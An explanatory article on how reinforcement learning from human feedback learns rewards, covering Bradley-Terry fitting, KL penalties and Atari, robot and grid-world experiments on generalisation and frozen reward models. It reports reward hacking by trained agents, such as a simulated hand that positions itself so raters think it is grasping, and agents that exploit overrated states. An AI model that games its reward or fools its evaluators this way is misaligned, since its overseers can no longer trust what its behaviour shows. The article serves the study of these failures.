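# Whether deep reinforcement learning from human feedback generalises across similar tasks and grows more accurate with more feedback

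## How a reward is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. A person compares two examples of that behaviour, such as two answers to a question or two short clips of a simulated robot, and picks the better one. A neural network learns from many such choices to predict what people will prefer, and further training pushes the system toward behaviour that the network scores highly. Researchers first made the method work at scale on video games and robot simulations, and it reached the public in 2022 with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

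The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Someone watching can tell whether the egg is scrambled well, but any simple formula over the robot's sensor readings will leave something out, so the robot may maximise the formula without producing an edible egg.

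However, people can judge only a small fraction of what such a system does. The method therefore depends on how well the network extends their judgements to behaviour and tasks that nobody has judged, and on whether more judgements make it more accurate.

### The training loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts and its environment returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does next. In deep reinforcement learning, that rule is a neural network. Training makes actions that lead to high reward more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a thermostat as an example. The policy reads the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. It starts by switching the heater at random and learns to turn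 it on when the room is cold. This method requires someone to be able to write down the rule for giving reward.

RLHF puts a reward model in place of the written rule. The reward model is a second neural network, which takes in a piece of behaviour and gives back a score. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
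2. A program picks pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from what the policy has been doing. A person marks one clip as better, calls them equal, or says that they cannot be compared, in which case the program discards the pair.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons gathered so far, and its updated version goes back to the first process.

The policy then changes, so the next clips show different behaviour. In the 2017 experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Comparisons collected this way, on the current policy while it is still training, are called online feedback. It takes less work to collect the comparisons first, fit the reward model once, and train the policy against that frozen model without further feedback.

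In chat assistants, the policy is the language model. Its action is a whole answer to a prompt, and the reward model gives that answer a single score. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps. It taught a pretrained model to follow instructions with about 10,000 examples, fitted a reward model to comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the instruction-trained language model, with a small added layer that outputs one number. It therefore encodes a good deal about language before it is trained on any comparisons. The reward models of 2017 had no equivalent knowledge, which probably matters a lot when comparing results on games with results on text.

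*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates learning what to achieve (the reward model) from learning how to achieve it (the policy). When an agent misbehaves, its developers can check whether the reward model gave the wrong scores or the policy failed to earn good ones. They can also use a more capable agent in the same setup. The person giving feedback only has to judge outcomes, not work out which earlier action deserves the credit. The proposal explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

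For mathematics and code, developers now often reward language models using a program that checks the answer instead of human feedback. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes two largely separate tracks, with checkable rewards used for reasoning and preference methods for open-ended requests. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) makes the same distinction and confines rule-based checking to easily verified tasks with known answers. Rubrics, which are written criteria that a language model applies to each answer, partly fill the gap by covering open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that they depend strongly on the judging model. Many developers also skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

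### From choices to scores

A comparison says which of two things is better, and the policy needs a number. The usual bridge between them is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R(A) for the total reward the model assigns to clip A, summed over its steps, and R(B) for the total of clip B. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

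Suppose the totals are 2.0 and 1.0. The exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the model predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Equal totals give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Fitting the model means making the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice:

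loss = −log P(preferred item over rejected item).

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if the person picks the second. A tie counts as half of each choice, so its loss is 0.81. Training adjusts the network to lower the summed loss over all comparisons, and choices the network rated less likely have a larger effect. In the example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the clips' total predicted rewards has size 0.27 if the person picks the first clip and 0.73 if the person picks the second.

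Adding 10 to both totals, making them 12.0 and 11.0, multiplies both exponentials by the same factor. The factor cancels, so the prediction is still 73% and the loss is unchanged. Comparisons determine differences in reward but not its zero point. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, proves a version of this that applies to chat models. Adding any amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect comparisons between two answers to that prompt. A score of 4 for a recipe and 2 for a piece of legal advice therefore doesn't show that the recipe was the better answer.

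Because the reward's zero point was undetermined, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to an average of zero before training the policy on them. This can cause problems in a game that can end early, where a small positive reward on every step favours long games and a small negative one favours short games. These two cases cannot be distinguished by comparing clips of equal length.

The formula also simplifies how people choose. Raters make mistakes even when the difference is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the 73% to 71% and caps the prediction at 95%, however large the gap. Umer and colleagues object that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no assignment of single scores can reproduce.

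The more serious problem for generalisation is that many rewards fit the same choices. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a rater compares two answers to a medical question and picks the cautious one over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. That choice doesn't show how much the rater valued caution, how much they minded length, or how they would rank two longer answers. More comparisons narrow the possibilities. Proofs that the fitted reward converges on the true one assume that people's choices follow the formula, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the comparisons cover those features. A deep network trained on the choices of a few dozen contractors has no such guarantee.

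### KL divergence and best-of-n

Training a policy on a learned score requires choosing how strongly to optimise for that score. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting policy, and is zero if the two are identical. To calculate it, researchers sample many answers from the trained policy, divide each answer's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios.

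Developers of chat models commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward. The policy then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the price of moving. For a fixed reward model the best policy has a simple form, which Zhao derives: multiply the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward / β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting policy gives two answers equally often and they score 2.0 and 1.0. With β at 10, the better-scoring answer rises from 50% to 52%. With β at 1 it reaches 73%, a KL divergence of 0.11. With β at 0.2 it reaches 99%, a divergence of 0.65, and the other answer has all but disappeared.

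Zhao gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. Without it, the policy could also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models removed the penalty, partly because checkable rewards were less prone to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

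Best-of-n selects answers that the reward model scores highly, without training the policy. The policy draws n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. At n = 1 this changes nothing, while at n = 100 the user sees the top 1% by reward-model score, so n controls the amount of optimisation, much as β does. Best-of-n is an easy way to test a reward model, since only the strength of selection on its scores varies.

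### Why training the policy moves the target

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. It often has an outside cause, such as a hospital buying a new scanner, but in RLHF the training procedure itself causes it. The reward model is trained on behaviour from an earlier policy. Training then changes the policy, as intended, and the reward model has to score kinds of behaviour that were not in its training data.

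Zhao uses length as an example. Annotators often prefer detailed answers because terse ones leave out important qualifications. A reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and this may be a good rule for the answers people compared. Training then makes the policy's answers longer, until they soon exceed nearly all the answers in the comparisons. The score keeps rising even though the extra words are padding.

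The reward model also overrates these new inputs more than it would a random sample of unfamiliar ones, because training selects answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Even if the model's errors average out to zero over all possible answers, they won't average out over the answers that training selects. Umer and colleagues add that a single score combines helpfulness, accuracy, safety and style, so training tends to favour whichever of these affects the score most. They replaced the single score with several and added a controller that intervenes when one begins to dominate. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges the answers, the length-corrected win rate rose from 42% to 57%, and the answers got shorter. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the extra scores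 contributed by themselves.

The KL penalty slows the drift, and online feedback tracks it by asking people to judge the policy's current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues report that this prevented their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The value of more feedback therefore depends on which behaviour people compare. Extra comparisons of current behaviour cover the cases the reward model gets wrong, while the same number of comparisons of old behaviour may improve it where it was already adequate.

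### Four kinds of generalisation

"A learned reward generalises" can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. For example, a robot arm may have learned from people's comparisons to clear a table.

As training continues, the arm does things that no clip showed. It might stack the plates higher than before, or slide them off the edge, where the camera cannot see them. To score these correctly, the reward model must generalise to new behaviour on the same task, and every successful run of RLHF needs some generalisation of this kind.

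Suppose next that an engineer freezes the finished reward model and uses it to train a second arm from scratch. The reward model must then generalise to a new agent on the same task. This is harder than it sounds because the second arm may make mistakes the first never made, which people never had the chance to rate lower.

Loading a dishwasher involves the same plates and gripping as clearing a table, but differs in what counts as finished. Clearing the table is the source task, on which people gave their feedback, and loading the dishwasher is the target task, on which someone hopes to reuse that feedback. Both the reward model and the trained policy can be transferred to the target task, and one may transfer better than the other. For example, an arm may grip plates well at the dishwasher even though the old reward model's scores are useless there.

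Last, the people may be new, as when a different household wants the plates rinsed first. The behaviour and the task can then match the training data exactly while the right verdict differs, and more comparisons from the first household will never reveal that difference. Leike and colleagues deliberately left the question of whose preferences to learn outside their proposal.

### Two measures of success

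Preference accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred item higher. Random guessing would get about 50%. The measure takes little compute, requires no reinforcement learning, and suits a model that has learned only the differences between scores.

Disagreement among people also limits how accurate a reward model can be. Suppose 73% of people prefer the first of two answers. A reward model that ranks the first answer higher will match a randomly chosen person 73% of the time, which is the best any model can do on that pair. Two people picked at random would agree on the pair only 61% of the time, so a reward model that sides with the majority can match annotators better than they match one another. Over a whole dataset, the limit is the average size of the majority. More comparisons can bring a model up to this limit but not past it, so an accuracy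 of 73% could be mediocre or the best possible, depending on how much the annotators agree. Zhao warns that disagreement isn't always noise, and that high overall accuracy can hide systematic failure for a minority of raters.

The other measure is the true reward, which is what the feedback was meant to convey. To measure it, experimenters usually need a task where they already know the answer. They can hide a game's score from the agent, train it on comparisons, and then check its score. They can also remove human error by using synthetic feedback, where a program with access to the score answers the comparisons. For text, they can treat the output of a large "gold" reward model as the true reward and train a smaller model on labels the large one produces.

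The two measures can give very different results. If a reward model ranks 99 of 100 possible answers perfectly but puts the one worthless answer at the top, it gets 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs wrong, so its preference accuracy is 98%. Best-of-n over all 100 answers will still pick the worthless one every time. Accuracy weights every pair equally, whereas optimisation depends on the top of the ranking, where a held-out set may contain very few pairs. With real people and open-ended tasks there is no hidden score to check against, and the nearest substitute is to show people what the finished policy does and ask them to compare again.

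## Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues tested learned rewards against hidden scores on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues later used nine games and four amounts of feedback in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), and also tested what happens when the feedback stops.

### Training without the score

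The robot tasks ran in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In some, the agent had to move a jointed body such as a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant". In others, it had to balance a pendulum on a cart or reach a target with an arm. The Atari games were BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each task had its own reward model, trained from scratch. In the games, this model had to learn to interpret the screen from a few thousand comparisons.

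Atari games show the score on the screen, so Christiano and colleagues blacked out that area to hide it from the agent. Ending an episode whenever the robot falls over would also reveal that falling is bad, so they replaced these endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about like everything else.

Contractors made most of the comparisons. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and, for Atari, played the game for five minutes. They then compared clips lasting about 1.5 seconds for robots and 1.7 seconds for games. Their instructions were to judge only what happened in the clip, regardless of how the agent had got there. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

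Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and used their average as the reward. To choose which clips to show people, they drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept the pairs on which the three models disagreed most, expecting answers about those pairs to be the most informative. On some tasks, however, pairs picked at random gave better results. Ibarz and colleagues went back to random selection because selecting by disagreement brought no improvement and slowed the updates.

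Recent studies of simulated robots have mostly found the same. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on 12 control tasks. Only one selection rule did at least as well as random choice with all five, and it used an estimate of how much information an answer would give rather than disagreement. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, got a modest gain on a simulated cheetah by picking the most uncertain pairs, and a larger one by showing longer clips. Christiano and colleagues had also found that one comparison of two clips taught the reward model much more than one comparison of two single frames.

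### Results by number of comparisons

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward. Their training was less stable, but their average performance was similar on all eight tasks. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward.

That last result is odd, since the program that answered the comparisons based its answers only on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better "shaped", meaning that it also gave points for behaviour that usually comes just before a reward. A shaped reward is easier to learn from because the agent finds out sooner that it is making progress. One reviewer of their paper found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. Another suspected that people's comparisons partly reflect value,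 the reward they expect to follow from a situation, and asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. A change in the scale of the rewards could also have produced such a small advantage. Still, the shaping explanation is plausible, and shaping also seems to have caused some of the worst failures.

The Atari games were harder than the simulated robot tasks. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert they eventually came close but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout they never matched it, though they improved a good deal. The Breakout agent reached a score of about 20, or 50 with enough comparisons.

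With 5,500 human comparisons, the results were even more uneven. The Qbert agent did not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In *Learning through human feedback*, a DeepMind post about the same experiments, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) say that the method "failed to work at all" in Qbert and Breakout. In Enduro, a driving game, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score. An agent pressing buttons at random almost never overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. The contractors favoured any progress toward overtaking, so their comparisons gave the agent more to learn from.

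### People compared with programs

On the robot tasks, human comparisons were generally between half as useful as synthetic ones and equally useful. The exception was the ant task, where human feedback did clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. On most Atari games, human feedback did as well as or slightly worse than synthetic feedback with the same number of comparisons, and often about as well as synthetic feedback with 40% fewer comparisons. Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the weaker Atari results: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and contractors working at uneven hours, which bunched the comparisons around a few stages of training. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences between human and synthetic feedback don't mean much.

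The method was meant for goals that have no score, and the researchers tried a few. They used 900 comparisons to teach the hopper to do backflips, 800 to teach the cheetah to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro driver to stay level with other cars. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, during which the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip by hand, and the result was less elegant. The Enduro driver stayed level for much of the time but did worse when the background changed, which is a small case of distribution shift within a single game.

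Experiments like these are still fairly rare. *B-Pref* and similar benchmarks rely on simulated teachers, and *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on human preferences uses a program's answers instead of people's because people cost too much. Much of the evidence in this area about amounts of feedback therefore comes from feedback that is error-free or artificially noisy.

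### Feedback at the start or throughout

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. In one variant, they collected roughly the usual number of synthetic comparisons, but all at the beginning of training. This variant did poorly. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy went on to maximise that part.

Pong is the clearest example. A player scores by getting the ball past the opponent and loses a point by missing it. Some agents trained with up-front feedback learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. This is probably because a beginner loses almost every point. Clips from the start of training therefore show plenty of misses but very few winning shots, so the reward model has few examples from which to learn that winning a point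 is better than returning the ball.

Leike, Martic and Legg attribute such behaviour to the reward model predicting too high a reward for situations that nobody had judged. A person still giving feedback would see the long rallies in the next batch of clips and could mark a clip with a winning shot as better.

If late feedback is so useful, one might save most of it for the end. But the reward model has to be reasonable from the beginning, because a policy trained on a bad one may settle into a bad habit that it never leaves. Christiano and colleagues compromised. On the robot tasks they collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy, which is 175 out of 700, and spread the rest over training at a falling rate. For Atari they collected 500 at the start, and after T steps of training the rate was roughly proportional to

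5 million / (T + 5 million).

People answer half as many comparisons per step at 5 million steps as at the start, and one eleventh as many at 50 million, when training ends. Ibarz and colleagues used nearly the same schedule, with 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 afterwards. Under this schedule, people would answer about 1,800 of those 6,300 in the first tenth of training and about 1,600 in the second half.

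In the 2017 Atari runs, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would carry enough weight as the agent's behaviour changed. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, nearly half had dropped out of the training data. More feedback therefore extended the supply of fresh comparisons as much as it enlarged the dataset.

### Nine games and four amounts of feedback

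In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues dropped Space Invaders and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, three games in which an agent must explore for a long time before it earns any reward. They also replaced the 2017 reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusted the agent's policy directly, with deep Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. In most of their experiments, the agent first learned to imitate an expert player's recorded games and then trained on comparisons. They tested schedules of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons, mostly synthetic, and ran each three times.

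For the six games that both studies covered, they give scores for agents trained without the expert's recordings:

| Game | 2017 agent, 3,300 comparisons | 2017 agent, 5,500 comparisons | 2018 agent, 3,400 comparisons | 2018 agent, 6,800 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
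| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Across the twelve pairings of a game with an agent, extra comparisons raised the score in five, left it unchanged in five and lowered it in two. Some of this variation is noise, because there were so few runs. But changing the learning algorithm often made a bigger difference than adding thousands of comparisons. On Enduro, the 2017 agent scored zero and the 2018 agent scored 1,600, while on BeamRider the 2017 agent scored more than three times as much as the 2018 agent. A poor score in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is poor.

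With the expert's recordings, the agents did better on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Qbert and BeamRider as the number of comparisons increased. Without the recordings, extra comparisons did not help on Hero, and the agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. More comparisons can't help an agent that never gets near the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, because it never produces a clip of getting the key. Every comparison is then between two clips in which nothing good happens, so the reward model can't learn that getting the key is good.

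Scores in the other games did not improve with more feedback, for reasons that differed by game. In Pong, agents scored close to the maximum with very little synthetic feedback, although those trained on human comparisons did improve with more. In Enduro, the expert averaged a mediocre 641 points, and imitating the expert held the agent back. More comparisons helped only when the agent had no recordings to imitate. Breakout scores depended heavily on whether an agent happened to discover how to tunnel behind the wall of bricks, which the expert never did.

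In Seaquest, the most instructive of these games, the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, and the agents never learned to surface. With the usual end of the game removed, running out of air brought only a small penalty, and the extra time spent shooting more than made up for it. The comparisons also gave little indication that bringing a full load of divers to the surface is worth far more than shooting fish, because comparing 10 points with 11 gets the same answer as comparing 10 with 100. To learn the difference, the model needs other pairs that link the values in between. After 6,800 comparisons the agent scored about 500, while the same kind of agent trained on the true score got 12,400.

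The agent trained on comparisons scored lower than the agent trained on the game score in seven of the nine games, with the widest gap in Seaquest. In Hero it scored 35,000 against 106,000. It scored higher in Pong and Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the two agents weren't trained on equal terms, since theirs got feedback on under 1% of its experience and the other saw the score at every step. That is a fair defence of the method's efficiency, but after several thousand comparisons the agent still fell well short of the attainable score in most of these games.

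### Wrong answers and different goals

The human annotators in the 2018 study made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their comparisons. To see how much this mattered, Ibarz and colleagues had the program give wrong answers at various rates. Similar error rates made little difference in most games but severely reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where informative comparisons are already scarce.

Later studies have found more sensitivity to wrong answers. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark, simulated several kinds of imperfect teacher and found that existing methods often performed poorly when the teacher made mistakes. Adikari and colleagues flipped up to 15% of the answers on their simulated cheetah task. Their own method held up fairly well, but the strongest rival got worse. The effect of a given error rate therefore seems to depend on both the task and the algorithm, so the reassuring result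 for most Atari games may not hold in other settings.

Agents trained on human feedback did clearly worse than those trained on synthetic feedback in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in BeamRider. Annotators' mistakes were only part of the problem, as they were often trying to be helpful. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game takes no points away for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes earned more reward by letting the ball past and getting an easy hit on the restart. Analysis of the comparisons also showed that annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues say this produced "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating something pointless.

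All of this happened while people were still giving feedback. Online comparisons can correct a reward model that predicts people's answers wrongly, but in these cases the model predicted them correctly and the answers favoured something other than a high game score. OpenAI reports a similar problem with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, and people approved because it looked as if it were grasping. More comparisons of the same video would presumably have made the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. The developers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

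### Freezing the reward model

The most informative experiment in the 2018 paper tested whether a finished reward model is good enough to use by itself. For each game, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run with the full 6,800 comparisons, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had a fully trained reward model from its first step and the original had to start with a crude one that kept changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. The training curves for these three games all show over-optimisation. The predicted reward kept rising, while the hidden game score climbed for a while and then collapsed.

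*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the agents' behaviour in two of the games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the character has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, a suspect hides at a window, and the agent paced left and right underneath, sometimes jumping up and missing.

The paper's explanation for the ladder is again shaping. A learned reward tends to give points for being in a promising position as well as for the result it leads to. This is useful while the agent is learning, and may be why some agents with 1,400 comparisons outdid those with the true reward. But if standing at the top of the ladder earns points at every step, and taking the key stops those points, the best policy is to stay on the ladder. The pacing in Private Eye looks like a simpler error, in which the model gave points for almost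 catching the suspect.

Such errors are easy to miss in a short clip. Ibarz and colleagues compared the predicted reward with the true reward over stretches of 25 steps, the length of a clip, and 1,000 steps, and found that the two agreed better over the longer stretches. Over the shorter ones, the model often predicted the reward slightly too early or too late. This is harmless in ordinary play, but an agent can exploit it if it can repeat the moment just before the reward indefinitely.

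The problem is also hard to predict from how well the model fits its comparisons. The model for Enduro had the worst fit of the nine, with a training loss more than four times the lowest possible, because the program ranked one clip above another even when they differed by a single point. Enduro agents still drove well, since the model had learned the large differences, such as crashes. The models for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye came fairly close to the lowest possible loss, but these were two of the three games that collapsed.

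Part of this comes from how the loss is calculated. In games where points are rare, most pairs of clips are ties, and the lowest possible loss on a tie is 0.693, which a model gets by giving both clips the same score. If 90% of the pairs are ties, the lowest possible average loss is 0.624, and a useless model that gives every clip the same score gets 0.693, only 11% worse. A low loss in such a game is therefore weak evidence that the model scores the few important moments correctly.

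Agents trained with online feedback also found loopholes. Ibarz and colleagues saw scores drop for a time while the predicted reward rose, especially when the comparisons contained errors. These episodes ended, and exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen. Once an agent spends much of its time standing on a ladder, clips of this appear for comparison, the annotator marks them as worse than clips where something happens, and the next version of the reward model no longer rewards this behaviour. The correction doesn't need to be instant, as human annotators in this study answered in batches about every six hours.

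The frozen test is a harder test of the reward model than the Pong test with up-front feedback. The Pong model had seen only early, clumsy play, so it was likely to score skilled play wrongly. The frozen models had seen comparisons from the whole of a successful run, yet a new agent still found something they had never had to score. Leike and colleagues concluded from results like these that a reward model must be accurate in situations the agent has never visited, so that it can steer the agent toward good ones and away from bad ones. They call exploitation of the reward model possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. Other researchers have since retrained agents on learned rewards in different settings, and developers of language models have used a KL penalty to try to limit the damage from exploitation between batches of feedback.

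### One game at a time

In the full 2018 schedule, people or programs judged at most 340,000 steps of play (6,800 pairs of 25-step clips) out of 50 million, or 0.7%. The reward model had to score the rest without feedback, and most of the agent's behaviour was new as it went from pressing buttons at random to playing competently. The model's scores were good enough to train the agent on many of the games and nearly all the robot tasks. This is solid evidence that a learned reward can generalise to new behaviour on the same task, as long as someone keeps checking the behaviour that training produces. The frozen reward models also worked tolerably in six of the nine games, so an old reward model can sometimes still work for a new agent.

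Far less feedback is enough under easier conditions. Zhou and Biyik trained reward models on only 60 synthetic comparisons, and policies trained with these models performed as well as, or slightly worse than, policies trained on the true reward. The policies learned only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so they had much less opportunity to reach situations not covered by the reward model's training data. When the comparisons came from a crowd of real people, none of the five methods they tested predicted the answers well.

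Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Ibarz and colleagues tested whether anything learned on one game carries over to another. They used the same network design and mostly the same settings across games, but the reward model for Breakout used nothing learned from Pong, even though both games involve hitting a ball with a paddle. The two Enduro goals, overtaking and staying level, each needed separate comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues came closest to reuse when they started the reward model with layers from a network already trained to recognise photographs, which slightly reduced the number of comparisons needed on a few games. Three years later, *B-Pref* still listed the robustness of learned rewards in new environments among the topics it had not explored in depth.

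## Training a new agent on a reward learned earlier

In a retraining test, a new agent trains on a frozen reward model and experimenters measure how much true reward it collects. Ibarz and colleagues ran this test briefly on Atari games. Several later studies used it more extensively, mostly on simulated robots and small grid worlds.

An agent that trains alongside a reward model has an easier job than a new agent that trains on the final version. Suppose a robot is learning to run. The reward model first has to distinguish falling from shuffling, and later shuffling from running. If later updates make its scores for falling less accurate, the first agent isn't affected, because it no longer falls. A new agent starts by falling over and has to learn from the final model at every stage.

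Some of what people taught the first agent may therefore be retained only in its policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a method hasn't really learned a reward function if its reward can't train a new agent. It has trained one policy, with the reward model as a useful aid. That is enough for someone who only needs this policy in the environment where it trained, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse the feedback later with a different network or a better learning algorithm.

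### More training for the first agent

McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large movements. A program answered 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread evenly over 50 rounds. Between rounds, the first agent trained on the current reward model. The researchers varied only the length of this training, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total (20,000 to 160,000 per round). For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each, for a total of 50 retrainings.

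Larger budgets helped the first agent but hurt new agents trained on the learned rewards. Most papers judge a reward by the first agent's score, and an engineer who chose among these rewards that way would have tended to pick the worst ones for retraining.

The clips used in the comparisons may explain this. In an example run with 1 million steps, they showed running that ranged from bad to good. With 8 million steps, the first agent became good early, so most of its clips showed good running and few showed the transition from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues think that the reward model then overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to an agent that couldn't run yet. They didn't test this directly, for example by changing the mix of clips while keeping the budget fixed.

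If they are right, the problem is the reverse of the one in Pong, where a reward model trained only on early play failed to reward winning points. A reward model used to train a new agent would need comparisons from every stage of training. Christiano and colleagues dropped the oldest comparisons in Atari, which suits an agent that is improving but would presumably make the final reward model worse for training a new one.

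The effect did not appear in a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to reach one corner. Extra training for the first agent did no clear harm to new agents, which scored slightly higher than the first ones. McKinney and colleagues suggest that such a small grid leaves little room for gradual decline, since the first agent either finds the best route under the learned reward or fails to explore at all. The HalfCheetah result comes from only one robot, with a very simple true reward and a program giving the answers, so it is unclear whether the same effect caused the failures in Atari.

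### Rewards in rooms nobody visited

A larger grid shows more clearly how a frozen reward can mislead a new agent. A wall with a gap two cells wide divides the 20-by-20 grid into an inside room and an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. McKinney and colleagues trained reward models on 2,500 synthetic comparisons, a tenth of them from random behaviour at the start. The first agent soon learned to stay inside, so the comparisons contained little about the outside room.

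The reward model still outputs a number for every cell outside, but the comparisons barely constrain these numbers, and some were higher than any in the inside room. The best policy under such a reward is to leave through the gap and stand on the overrated cell. With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with a true reward near zero.

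The researchers then averaged the outputs of five reward models, as Christiano and colleagues had done with three. Across 20 repetitions, every new agent did at least as well as the corresponding first agent. Averaging made almost no difference to the first agents, so without retraining it would have seemed a waste of computing power.

A made-up calculation shows why averaging can matter so much here. Suppose staying inside scores 10, and a model's scores for 200 unvisited cells scatter randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 200 is typically about 14, so the agent leaves. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 5/√5, or about 2.2. The highest score is then typically about 6, so the agent stays. Averaging helps because it makes extreme errors less likely, and a single one is enough to attract the agent, even though the five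 models have learned nothing more about the outside room.

This depends on the errors being independent. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the general formula for J models whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With five models and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by only 40%. In the example, the highest outside score is then typically about 10.6, and the agent leaves again. Even an unlimited number of models would lower that score only to 9.7.

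Errors that all the models share are also hard to detect. Afrin and Shihab prove that the models' scores alone can't reveal them, because a shared error looks exactly like a real difference in quality. Disagreement between models reveals only the errors that differ. This may partly explain why choosing clips by disagreement helped so little in Atari, though the 2018 study didn't examine it.

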